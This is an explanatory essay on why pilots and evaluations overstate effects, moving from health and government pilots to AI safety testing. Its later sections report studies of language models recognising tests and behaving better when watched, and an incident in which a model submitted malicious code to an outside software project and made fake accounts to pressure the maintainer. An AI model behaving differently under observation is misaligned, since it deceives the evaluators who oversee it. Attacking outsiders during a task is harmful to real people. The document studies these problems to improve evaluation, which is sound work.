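Even the fall in admissions came from sites with advantages. *Implementing new models of care* reports that 29 of the 50 vanguards won their places by showing that they had already made progress in changing local services. *Comparison of the impact of two national health and social care integration programmes* (Morciano, Checkland and colleagues, 2021) reports that the vanguards also had far more money and expert help than the Pioneers, an earlier group of areas that tried to integrate care. Thirteen areas belonged to both programmes, which makes it harder to separate their effects.

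The National Audit Office found that short-term financial pressures had diverted much of the money meant for transforming services, which weakened the vanguard programme's chances of success. NHS England also began spreading the new models before it knew whether they worked. Only a year into the programme, it told other areas that wanted transformation funding to explain how they would adopt them.

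### Seven features that favour the measure

A generalizability bias is a feature of a pilot that improves its result but will be absent at larger scale. The first four features in the table are usually generalizability biases. The other three make the intervention look more effective than it was in the pilot itself.

| Feature | How it raises the result | Traces in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Willing or capable sites | Their managers want the measure and have time for it | A call for bids; "readiness" as a criterion; no comparison with places that did not take part |
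| Expert delivery | Specialists make fewer mistakes than ordinary staff | Researchers or the measure's inventors among those who delivered it |
| Extra money and support | Pilot sites can fix problems that would defeat other sites | A grant, project manager or support team that is missing from the projected cost of expansion |
| Short duration | Staff are still enthusiastic and people have not found ways round the measure | Follow-up that ends when delivery does; no results by month |
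| Weak comparison | The control group gets something worse than current practice | A control described only as "no intervention", or an outdated product |
| Outcomes changed afterwards | Organisers can choose whichever result came out best | A main outcome that is missing from the summary; prominent subgroups; an unusual threshold for significance |
| Evaluation by the developer | The developer can make all these choices and decide what to publish | Authors who work for the developer; a test that the developer wrote; no access to the data |

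Vaganay (2016), in *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations*, cites an extreme case of a trial that used experts to deliver the treatment. The trial tested surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery in people without symptoms. It accepted only surgeons with excellent safety records, rejected 40% of applicants, and later barred surgeons whose patients had bad outcomes. The operation is meant to prevent strokes but can also cause them, so its net benefit depends on the surgeon's skill. In 46 sets of results that other surgeons published over the next five years, deaths from the operation were eight times as common as in the trial. The trial may have measured the benefit correctly for the surgeons it chose, but a patient with an average surgeon could expect a smaller benefit or none.

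A developer can run a pilot in a way that makes a chatbot filter look more effective than it would be in normal use. Engineers might read the logs every morning and correct the filter's mistakes by hand, which they could not do for 100 million users. They might compare the filter with an unprotected chatbot, even though the product already has another filter. Or they might test several versions and report only the best one.

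Suppose a developer tests five versions, each on 100 fresh harmful requests, and every version really blocks 80%. The best of the five will appear to block about 85% on average, just by chance. Testing that version again on new requests would remove this bias. If a report mentions only one version, readers may not know that others were tested.

Some of these features can also make a measure look less effective than it is. Researchers told Jowell about pilots that were too short for the policy to become established, and whose results wrongly suggested that it would fail. A capable site may also have little room to improve. For example, a hospital with very few infections is a poor place to show that a hygiene campaign works, however well it runs the campaign.

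### How much effects shrink in a larger trial

Researchers have estimated the effect of these features by comparing pilots with later trials of the same programmes. One comparison covered 39 programmes on childhood obesity, including some to improve children's diets and get them to exercise. The researchers checked each pair of studies for nine generalizability biases. The most common was delivery by unusually skilled people (19 pairs), followed by a shorter duration (15) and extra support for delivery (13).

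Each of these three biases was associated with an effect about 0.33 to 0.35 standard deviations smaller in the larger trial. A fourth, using different measurements in the pilot, was associated with a reduction of 0.36, but it occurred in only four pairs. The reductions can't simply be added, because the researchers analysed each bias separately and some pilots had more than one.

A reduction of this size can make an impressive programme marginal. If a pilot finds an effect of 0.5 standard deviations and the effect is 0.33 smaller in the larger trial, only 0.17 remains. A trial needs about 63 people per group to have 80% power to detect an effect of 0.5, but about 540 to detect 0.17. Researchers who base the larger trial's sample size on the pilot's result will therefore probably fail to detect the remaining effect.

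In eight pairs, the larger trial also relied on unusually skilled people, and the effect shrank by only 0.02 on average. One would expect this if skilled delivery had produced part of the pilots' results, but eight pairs are too few to confirm it.

Beets, von Klinggraeff and colleagues applied the method to 114 pairs of studies in *Impact of risk of generalizability biases in adult obesity interventions* (2022) and found at least one bias in 75% of the pairs. The effect fell from the pilot to the larger trial by an average of 0.41 standard deviations when the larger trial removed a bias present in the pilot, and still fell by 0.15 when neither study had a bias.

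The second figure is a useful baseline because we would expect some shrinkage even without any generalizability bias. Small pilots with promising results tend to overestimate effects, and researchers are more likely to follow up promising results. Subtracting the baseline leaves about 0.26 standard deviations that may be due to the biases. This estimate is also uncertain because nobody assigned the biases at random. In the childhood studies, 16 of the 19 pilots with skilled delivery had 100 participants or fewer, so small samples and skilled delivery tended to occur together.

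Members of the same team later applied the method to programmes against smoking, heavy drinking, violence and behaviour that spreads sexually transmitted infections. They express the change as a ratio:

> effect retained = effect in the larger trial ÷ effect in the pilot × 100%

In the example above, the programme retains 0.17 ÷ 0.5, or 34%, of its effect. A negative figure would mean that the larger trial found an effect in the opposite direction. The ratio is easy to interpret when the pilot's effect is large but erratic when that effect is close to zero.

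The obesity programmes all try to change people's habits, and their success depends a great deal on who delivers them. Software runs the same way whoever installs it, so a filter should lose less of its effect when someone other than the developer introduces it. An AI tool that requires staff to act on its warnings is more like the obesity programmes. If the developer's own trainers sit beside the staff during a pilot of such a tool, we should expect a substantially smaller effect in ordinary use, although the obesity studies don't show exactly how much smaller.

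Larger budgets do not seem to prevent these biases. In the childhood comparison, pilots funded by major public health agencies had them about as often as pilots with small university or charity grants. More than half of the well-funded pilots had skilled delivery or a shorter duration. The organisers may have wanted to give a new idea its best chance, or they may have needed a strong result to win the next grant.

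### Why British government pilots can look honest

*Evidence-based policy or policy-based evidence?* (Vaganay, 2014) examined 233 pilots that British government departments commissioned between 1997 and 2010, and found "little overt evidence of crude bias". Evaluations of a policy's outcomes or impact ran longer than evaluations of how staff delivered it, as they should. Pilots were no shorter when an election was near or when the policy came from the governing party's manifesto.

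Pilots tended to end sooner when ministers had already promised to introduce the policy nationally. In any given month, the odds of ending were at least three times as high for these pilots, often called pathfinders, as for other pilots of the same type. This could reflect impatience, or officials may have seen less need for evidence about a settled policy.

Vaganay's separate study of 68 employment pilots found no sign that the government favoured districts whose job centres were better at getting people into work. It did favour districts with many benefit claimants, which gave evaluators more participants and may have helped the people most in need. Only 13 of the 68 evaluations discussed whether the pilot districts were representative of the country.

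These findings are compatible with the obesity research, because Vaganay looked at duration, the choice of sites and the reporting of results, but did not measure who delivered the policies or how much extra support they had. Vaganay also compared pilots that the government was more committed to with pilots it was less committed to. If every pilot received the same generous support, that comparison would show no difference, even if the support had inflated all the results. A report can also say honestly that experts delivered the pilot, and a reader may still wrongly assume that ordinary staff would achieve the same result.

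The reporting of disappointing results is less reassuring. The thesis closely analysed six evaluation reports and found limited evidence of spin, meaning a presentation that makes a result look better than it was. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Government-Sponsored Policy Evaluations* (Vaganay, 2016) expanded the analysis to 13 reports, all of which had found no significant benefit on the main outcome. Each contained at least one feature associated with spin.

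That finding sounds worse than it is. The commonest feature, in 12 of the reports, was an analysis of subgroups that the evaluators had usually not justified in advance, and many honest evaluations contain one. But 12 of the 13 reports had at least one other feature, and some of these were serious:

- In an evaluation of restorative justice, in which offenders communicate with their victims, the eleventh outcome in the results became the main finding in the summary. It was the only outcome with a significant effect across all the sites.
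- The evaluation of Pathways to Work, a programme for people claiming incapacity benefits, treated a p-value of 0.09 as significant because the sample was relatively small. The sample had 3,291 people. Another evaluation for the same department used the usual threshold of 0.05 with fewer than 3,000.
- A pilot of benefit sanctions found no significant effect on how many people left benefits or found work. Its summary suggested that the aim had been to find out whether an impact evaluation was feasible.

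With 11 independent outcomes, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 43% if the intervention has no effect. The restorative justice result could be real, but moving it to the top of the summary hides the ten outcomes that came before it.

Because Vaganay selected reports with disappointing results, the 13 show what can happen when a sponsor has the most reason to want a better result, not how common spin is among government evaluations. Reports on more senior politicians' policies were no worse, and if anything slightly better, but 13 reports are too few to establish a pattern.

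### How much a favourable pilot should change a reader's mind

A pilot with several of these features is still evidence that the measure works, meaning that it would produce a worthwhile effect in ordinary use. The pilot should change a reader's mind less if a measure that does not work would often succeed under the same conditions.

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a new hospital checklist works. A neutral pilot uses typical hospitals and ordinary staff. It would succeed 80% of the time if the checklist works and 5% of the time if it does not. If the pilot succeeds, the reader's new probability is:

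> (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.87

A favourable pilot of a surgical checklist uses keen hospitals and puts a researcher in every operating theatre to make sure that staff complete the checklist. It would succeed 95% of the time if the checklist works, but also 50% of the time if it does not, because the researchers prevent some errors themselves.

| Pilot | Chance of success if the measure works | Chance of success if it does not | Reader's probability after a success | Reader's probability after a failure |
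|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 5% | 87% | 8% |
| Favourable | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |

Even if the checklist succeeds in the favourable pilot, it still probably doesn't work. A failure in that pilot is stronger evidence against the checklist than a failure in the neutral pilot, because the checklist made no difference even under conditions that favoured it.

The 50% figure is only an illustration, and the conclusion depends on it. If a checklist that does not work would succeed in the favourable pilot only 20% of the time, a success would raise the reader's probability that the checklist works to 67%. Readers can rarely know the true figure, but they can ask how the pilot might have succeeded even if the measure did not work. If they can think of several plausible ways, they should use a high figure.

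Poor reporting similarly weakens the evidence from a success. A reader who can't tell whether a pilot was neutral or designed to succeed, and considers both equally likely, should raise the probability that the intervention works to only 58% after a success. An organiser who ran a neutral pilot therefore has a good reason to describe its conditions in detail.

### When it makes sense to start with ideal conditions

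Many researchers deliberately begin with favourable conditions. ORBIT, a framework for developing treatments for obesity, recommends early tests on highly selected participants under ideal conditions, then tests on more typical people if the results are good. The case for this is that there is little point in paying for a larger trial if a treatment fails even with expert delivery and motivated participants.

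The figures above show when running a favourable pilot first saves money. If 30 of 100 new measures work, favourable pilots would eliminate 35 of the 70 that do not and one or two of the 30 that do. About 64 would go on to a neutral pilot. If the results of the two pilots are linked only by whether the measure works, about 25 would pass both, and about 93% of those would work. Running neutral pilots on all 100 would find slightly more that work, 24 compared with 23, but only 87% of the measures that passed would work.

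Running favourable pilots first makes about 37 in every 100 neutral pilots unnecessary, so it saves money if each favourable pilot costs less than about 37% as much as a neutral one. This is plausible for a chatbot filter, where the favourable pilot might be a one-day laboratory test and the neutral one a month-long trial with users. It is less plausible for a hospital pilot that needs a researcher in every operating theatre.

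The main objection is that success under ideal conditions creates pressure to expand at once. In the childhood obesity research, none of the 39 programmes appears to have had a second pilot before its larger trial, even though the results of many first pilots showed that one was needed. The larger trials could at least reveal the problem. A government or company that goes straight from a favourable pilot to general use skips the larger trial, which the strategy depends on.

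Critics of the strategy also argue that it favours the wrong measures. A simple checklist that any nurse can use might do slightly worse than an elaborate one when experts use them, but much better in an ordinary hospital. If funders choose whichever does best under ideal conditions, they may reject the more useful measure at the first stage. Researchers can reduce this risk by having ordinary staff deliver the measure even in a small early pilot. Many pilots in the obesity research did this, so it can be done on a small budget.

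### Registration, independent evaluators and unpublished data

Registration means publishing a dated plan before a pilot begins. A useful plan lists the sites, the people who will deliver the measure, the main outcome, the duration and the analysis. Vaganay's thesis recommends registration for all government evaluations and a public explanation of any later change to the plan.

Comparing an evaluation's plan with its final report can reveal changes to the outcomes, as it did for Pathways to Work. Vaganay obtained the department's original specification through Freedom of Information requests and compared it with the final report. Of the six planned outcomes, two were missing from the report and four had been replaced by only loosely related ones, such as employment after 18 months instead of leaving benefits within 12. The report also included two outcomes that were not in the specification.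 There may have been good reasons for the changes, but someone who read only the final report would not have known to ask for them.

Registration makes it easier to detect changed outcomes, but it does not make a pilot neutral. An organiser can register a plan to use the best hospitals and then follow it. A vague plan, such as one to measure "safety", also lets the organiser choose a favourable result later. AI developers can get round registration more easily than hospitals can. A developer can run a test suite privately in an afternoon, register the same test the next morning and report a success that it already expected. Testing on requests that someone else writes after registration would prevent this.

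An independent evaluator has less reason to want a particular result, but independence depends on the contract. The specification for Pathways to Work gave officials approval over the evaluators' questionnaires, formats for analysis and draft reports. Vaganay also cites a survey of academics who had done research for the British government, in which more than half said they had been asked to make significant changes to their drafts. Some of these requests correct errors. A contract can allow for that by letting the sponsor comment publicly while the evaluator keeps control of the conclusions and the right to publish them.

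Independent evaluators also depend on the data that the pilot recorded. The national evaluation of the vanguards could not determine whether the programme was worth its cost because there were no records of spending and savings. The National Audit Office found the programme harder to judge as a whole because sites were free to design their own changes. An evaluator is therefore most useful if they join before the pilot starts, while it is still possible to choose controls and collect the right data.

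Access to unpublished material can change an evaluator's conclusions even when the published report contains no false statements. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) is a recent example. It examines a company's assessment of its own models rather than a pilot, but in both cases the developer produces and selects the evidence. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

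METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A year without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguards work. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

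The review also shows that access has limits. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, and seeing more of a weak test's results can't make the test stronger. Outside readers can't examine the withheld examples, so they have to rely on METR's judgement of them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of how monitoring fails could help people evade it. A developer can still let a second evaluator see the same material, and can publish a description of what it withheld and why.

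## Checking what the participants knew about the test

Registration and independent evaluators limit the organisers' influence on a pilot's result, but participants can influence it too. They usually know they are being studied, and they often know what the organisers hope to find. A nurse may clean their hands more carefully while an observer is watching, and an AI model may answer a dangerous request differently if it looks like a test. The behaviour that the pilot records may therefore not continue in ordinary use.

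### How knowing about a pilot changes what people do

Suppose hospital staff clean their hands on 40% of the occasions when they should, but on 80% when an observer is on the ward. A hygiene campaign raises the unobserved rate to 60% and the observed rate to 85%. If observers watch the campaign wards and the control wards equally, they will estimate an effect of 5 percentage points, although the effect in ordinary conditions is 20 points. If they watch only the campaign wards and take the control rate from automatic counters, they will estimate an effect of 45 points.

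Being observed can change people's behaviour a lot. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley et al., 2014) used electronic counters in a hospital's soap and sanitiser dispensers. Staff used the dispensers about three times as often within sight of an auditor as elsewhere.

Expecting a benefit mainly affects what people report. A user who sees a "safer chat" label may rate an answer as less harmful because of the label, and someone who learns that they are in the control group may be disappointed and rate everything lower. Enthusiastic staff can affect the outcome itself. If nurses believe in a new checklist, they may spend more time with the patients who get it, and the benefit of the extra attention will look like an effect of the checklist.

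All of this is often called the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where researchers varied the lighting in the 1920s. For *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2011), Levitt and List recovered the original data, which scholars had believed lost. They did not find the pattern described in the usual account, in which the workers produced more after every change, even when the researchers dimmed the lights. The researchers had always changed the lights on a Sunday, when the factory was closed. Output rose the next day, but it also rose on Mondays when nobody had changed the lights. Levitt and List did find weaker signs that being observed may have affected the workers. For example, output responded more to the researchers' changes than to changes in daylight.

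The famous example is therefore poor evidence for the effect named after it, but the dispensers show that the effect can be large elsewhere. There is no standard amount to subtract for it when judging a pilot.

### Blinding and routine records

Blinding means keeping participants, staff or assessors from knowing who gets the intervention. Drug trials do this with a placebo. Surgeons can't be blinded to a checklist they fill in, but the person who later reads the patients' records for complications doesn't need to know which operations used one.

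Blinding assessors matters most when the outcome requires judgement. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the outcomes, most of which were subjective. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by an average of 36%. A much larger study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard and colleagues, 2020), found no average difference between trials with and without blinding. But it compared separate trials, which differ in many ways besides blinding, so the smaller study tests the effect of an assessor's knowledge more directly.

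To check whether blinding worked, evaluators can ask participants to guess which group they were in. With two equal groups, about half should guess correctly. If 80% do, something revealed their group, though it may have been the intervention's success.

Where blinding is impossible, evaluators can use records already collected for another purpose, such as police reports of collisions or a register of deaths. Few people change how they drive because crashes will later be counted for a study. Such records also cover both groups in the same way, before and after the pilot. They are less reliable if the intervention changes what people record, as a campaign to report medication errors does.

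Some safety interventions depend on participants knowing about them. Speed cameras work largely because drivers know about them, so blinding the drivers would remove the effect. A judge needs to know whether people will have the same knowledge after the pilot. Drivers will, because they will still see the camera next year, but nurses who were watched by an observer only during the pilot will not.

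### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so or acts on that recognition. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses the need to distinguish recognizing a test from saying so and from acting on it. A test result is misleading only if the model acts on the recognition, but statements are by far the easiest to count. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and evaluators usually have a second AI model search that reasoning for remarks that the task might be a test.

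Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured separately whether models recognised a test and whether they said so. They studied six open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. They recorded each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activity across the pairs to get a direction, then scored new prompts by where the model's activity fell along that direction.

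The score separated real users' conversations from questions in an honesty test, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Heidari and colleagues then gave each model 1,000 questions from the honesty test, three times each. For every model, at least 93.9% of the outputs stated no awareness of being tested, and no more than 0.2% clearly stated it or adapted to it. The models were hardly more likely to remark on being tested when given the prompts with the most test-like internal scores.

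A detectable difference in a model's internal activity between benchmark questions and real messages is weaker evidence that it recognizes tests than it may seem, because benchmark questions are tidier and the activity may reflect only that tidiness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 37 open models classified transcripts as tests or real use. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. On a set of prompts that included test requests in casual wording and ordinary requests in benchmark format, the best score fell to 0.622. Several models that had done well dropped to about chance because they had been classifying the format.

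Statements are also a poor guide to changes over time. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned a test in 11.0% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%. But when the testers asked afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Anyone who looked only at the spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware. Asking is imperfect too, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not have done so while working.

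Researchers hope to detect a model's unstated awareness of a test from its internal activity, but they can't yet do this reliably for individual answers. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for reading internal activity, including ten versions of the kind that Heidari and colleagues used. None reliably identified the answers with the sign. A method can therefore separate a large batch of test prompts from a batch of real ones and still fail to detect whether the model recognised a particular test.

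### The dispute over whether awareness inflates safety scores

Aranguri and Bloom (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, think that suspecting a test makes models score higher on safety. In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, they examined about 19 benchmarks and found that models mentioned a possible test in roughly 3% to 6% of responses. In those responses, the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than in the others.

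Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) reached a different conclusion from eight open-weight models and four benchmarks of 500 items each, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They ran three comparisons:

- They gave each model each prompt ten times and compared the answers that mentioned a test with those that did not. The shift was at most 3.7 percentage points, and appeared mainly on the safety benchmark.
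- They inserted a remark about being tested about a third of the way through the reasoning, and compared the result with an unrelated remark in the same place. This had almost no effect.
- They cut the reasoning off before the first mention of a test and had the model continue until it finished without one. This caused small shifts.

A remark about testing at the very start of the reasoning had a larger effect, shifting answers on the political benchmark 11.3 points towards non-committal ones. Knecht and colleagues infer that models settle on an answer early, so a later remark about testing mostly accompanies the answer rather than causing it.

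The disagreement comes partly from differences in method. A model is likely both to refuse a blatantly harmful request and to mention testing, so comparing responses to different requests can exaggerate the effect of awareness. Knecht and colleagues avoided this by comparing answers to the same prompt. They also intervened on the reasoning in all eight models, whereas Aranguri and Bloom's causal results come from one model on one benchmark.

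Other choices made it harder for Knecht and colleagues to find an effect. When they compared answers with and without spontaneous remarks about testing, they reduced each set of answers to its majority. If a model gave harmful answers 40% of the time when it did not mention a test and 10% when it did, the majority would usually be harmless in both cases and the difference would disappear. The models also behaved badly so rarely on the safety and alignment benchmarks that awareness of a test could improve their results only slightly. Averages across models can also hide opposite changes. One model became 26.1 points more left-leaning on the political benchmark after a remark about testing, while others moved towards noncommittal answers.

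Awareness of being tested may also make the same model more compliant in some cases and less compliant in others. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks that the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user is testing its limits. On one safety benchmark, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when the remark was of the first kind. A study that counts both kinds as "awareness" could report a small average effect.

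The two results are closer than their conclusions suggest. If 6% of responses mention a test, and that awareness raises their refusal rate by 18 points, the overall refusal rate rises by only about one point. Stated awareness alone is therefore unlikely to make a useless mitigation look impressive on ordinary benchmarks with open models.

Neither study establishes what effect unstated awareness has. If a model recognises most tests but mentions few of them, most of the answers labelled "unaware" are aware ones, and comparing the two groups will show little. Deleting the remark may also leave the recognition in place. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, removed every detected remark from the reasoning of models trained to write a certain kind of code more often in tests. One model still wrote that code 7 points more often in test-like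 settings, and another 65 points more often. Because the researchers had trained this behaviour into the models, the figures show that it can persist without the remarks, but not how often it arises without such training.

Comparing how models respond to different prompts avoids relying on their remarks about being tested. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that six models refused prompts labelled as tests 7.5 to 13 percentage points more often than prompts labelled as ordinary use. Cues in the prompt predicted refusals better than anything in the models' reasoning did. But the test prompts may also have been more harmful, which would produce the same pattern even if the models didn't recognise the tests.

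### Training that makes tests easier to recognise

A mitigation can lower the rate of bad behaviour in tests by making the model behave better or by making it recognise more tests. The measured rate combines the two:

> measured rate = share of tests unrecognised × rate when unrecognised + share recognised × rate when recognised

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of tests it does not recognise as tests and 2% of those it does. Before safety training it recognises 10% of tests, so the measured rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%. After training it recognises 70% and nothing else has changed, so the measured rate falls to 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%. The developer can report a 59% reduction, although in real use the model still misbehaves 20% of the time.

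Some evidence suggests that training makes tests easier for models to recognise. Heidari and colleagues tracked two models through training and found that the internal distinction was already present after the first stage, which uses general text, and became clearer after training on example answers. Nayan and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions raised their AUROC for identifying tests by 0.05 to 0.17, a larger gain than from a tenfold increase in model size. Aranguri and Bloom compared two versions of one model that were identical except that one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and that version mentioned tests nearly twice as often. None of this training was being tested as a mitigation, but developers use the same methods to make models safer.

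According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic looked for patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had grown during alignment training, and many of them related to content that seemed fake or suspicious. When researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. We would expect this if the model's good behaviour in tests depended partly on recognising them. However, suppression can also damage a model in other ways. Heidari and colleagues found that strong interventions of this type could make one model return empty answers.

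This problem affects a separate filter less. If a developer sends the same requests to the same model with the filter on and off, the model is equally likely to detect that it is being tested in both conditions. The filter may still have learned to catch requests worded like test prompts, in which case it would block fewer of those that real users write.

### The attack on a software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a cybersecurity exercise. The model had access to the real internet, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software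 project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack did no real harm.

The institute's researchers then built 100 simulated exercises and counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. The rate was much lower for later Anthropic models, at 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

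The fall in attacks is striking, but Järviniemi and colleagues say that they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment rather than greater awareness of the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would stay within its limits, in only 2% of runs. The later Anthropic models raised it much more often, and were also more likely to identify the test's purpose when the researchers asked afterwards. These later models usually gave the right reason for stopping, that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. This favours better alignment, but a model that suspected a test of its behaviour might give the same reason.

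GPT-5.5 also made no attacks, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so this result is weak evidence of what it would do without them.

The incident also suggests that models don't always look safer when they believe they are being tested. Mythos 5 often said that the maintainer was a simulated character, on weak evidence such as a project file written for AI coding assistants, and carried on. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. The model attacked in every run they observed, although it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They interpret this as a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whichever conclusion lets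 it finish the task.

Believing that the target is fake can therefore encourage bad behaviour, while suspecting that one's conduct is being checked can discourage it. A judge should ask which of these beliefs "awareness" refers to in a report. GPT-6 Astra, for example, said in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, yet attacked in 32%. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says that the situation is simulated, because Mythos 5 also said that about a real person. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model suspects that its conduct is being tested.

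### Checks to ask for

Evaluators can show a model one transcript from a test and one from real use, and ask which is the test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), using logs of their institute's own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They built a simulation with the same tools and instructions and ran the same everyday tasks in it. The most successful model identified the simulation only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

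The same simulation was less convincing when the tasks gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research, and the models still found these transcripts more test-like than real ones. A realistic setting doesn't make an unusual task seem normal, which fits the finding in *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* that awareness depends on how plausible the task is, not on how realistic the scenario looks. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but this is less reassuring because the models could identify the tests. They also point out that if a model would meet the same unusual task in real use, it would probably suspect a test there too, so the test would still be a fair guide to its behavior.

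Evaluators can rewrite the test prompts to look like real use, keeping each request's meaning but removing the tidy format, the multiple-choice options and any obviously malicious character. If the mitigation's effect shrinks after the rewriting, the effect may have depended on the test's appearance. Rewriting can also change how harmful a request seems, so human graders should check that both versions ask for the same thing. The model may still recognize the rewritten prompts as tests. Nayan and colleagues found that rewriting could push the accuracy of a model's stated classifications below chance while its internal activity still separated tests from real use almost perfectly.

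Evaluators can attach different labels to the same request and see whether the answer changes. Across 35 models, Nayan and colleagues found that adding a statement that a grader would assess the response cut compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%. Adding a statement that the situation was real cut it to 12.2%. Not every shift is therefore a reaction to being tested, since a model may take more care when told that the stakes are real. As a control, the researchers ran identical harmless prompts twice, and the results differed by only 0.14 percentage points on average.

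In a pilot of a mitigation, evaluators should test every prompt label with and without the mitigation. If training cuts harmful answers by 10 points when the prompt mentions a grader but by only 2 points when it doesn't, the 2-point drop is probably the better guide to real use.

A report should give the rate of awareness with and without the mitigation, measured both by the model's spontaneous remarks and by its answers to a later question. Both measures are needed because they can give different results. Souly and colleagues found that when the models wrote out their reasoning, a preview version of Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5, but it was slightly better at identifying tests when asked. Evaluators with access to a model's word probabilities can also estimate how likely the model was to mention a test, even in answers where it did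 not. Aranguri explores this method in *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*.

If the two rates are similar, awareness is a less likely explanation for the mitigation's effect. If awareness rose, a developer may try to correct for this by looking only at the answers that don't mention a test. This can fail badly, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In the earlier example, the trained model recognises 70% of tests. If it mentions only a seventh of those, 90% of its answers don't mention a test, but it recognised the test in two-thirds of these. It misbehaves in 8% of the answers that don't mention a test. If the model also mentioned a seventh of the tests it recognised before training, the equivalent rate then was about 18%, so the training still appears to work after the correction.

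During a staged release, the developer can compare how often harmful answers appear in random samples of ordinary conversations with and without the mitigation. This is the closest equivalent to using police records of collisions, because nobody wrote the conversations as a test. It works only for harms common enough to appear in the samples, and the developer needs a lawful way to read what users wrote. For an attack like the one on the software maintainer, waiting for real cases would be unacceptable, so evaluators have to rely on simulations, which the model may recognise as tests.

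## Judging whether the result would hold in other places and at full scale

A pilot can measure people's real behaviour accurately but poorly predict results elsewhere, because the intervention may depend on something that only the pilot sites had. For example, deaths after surgery almost halved when eight hospitals piloted the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. But when 101 hospitals in the Canadian province of Ontario adopted checklists, deaths fell so little that chance could explain the drop.

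### The checklist pilot and the Ontario mandate

The surgical team goes through the checklist's 19 items aloud, some before the anaesthetic, some before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the room. Among other things, the team confirms the patient's identity, checks that the patient has had antibiotics in time, and counts the sponges. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

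The eight hospitals were in places as different as Seattle, London and rural Tanzania, which is unusually varied for a pilot. They also had unusual support, as each had a local investigator to lead the project, the backing of its management, and a visit from the main research team. The hospitals had 160 operating rooms in total, but each used only one to four of its rooms for the study.

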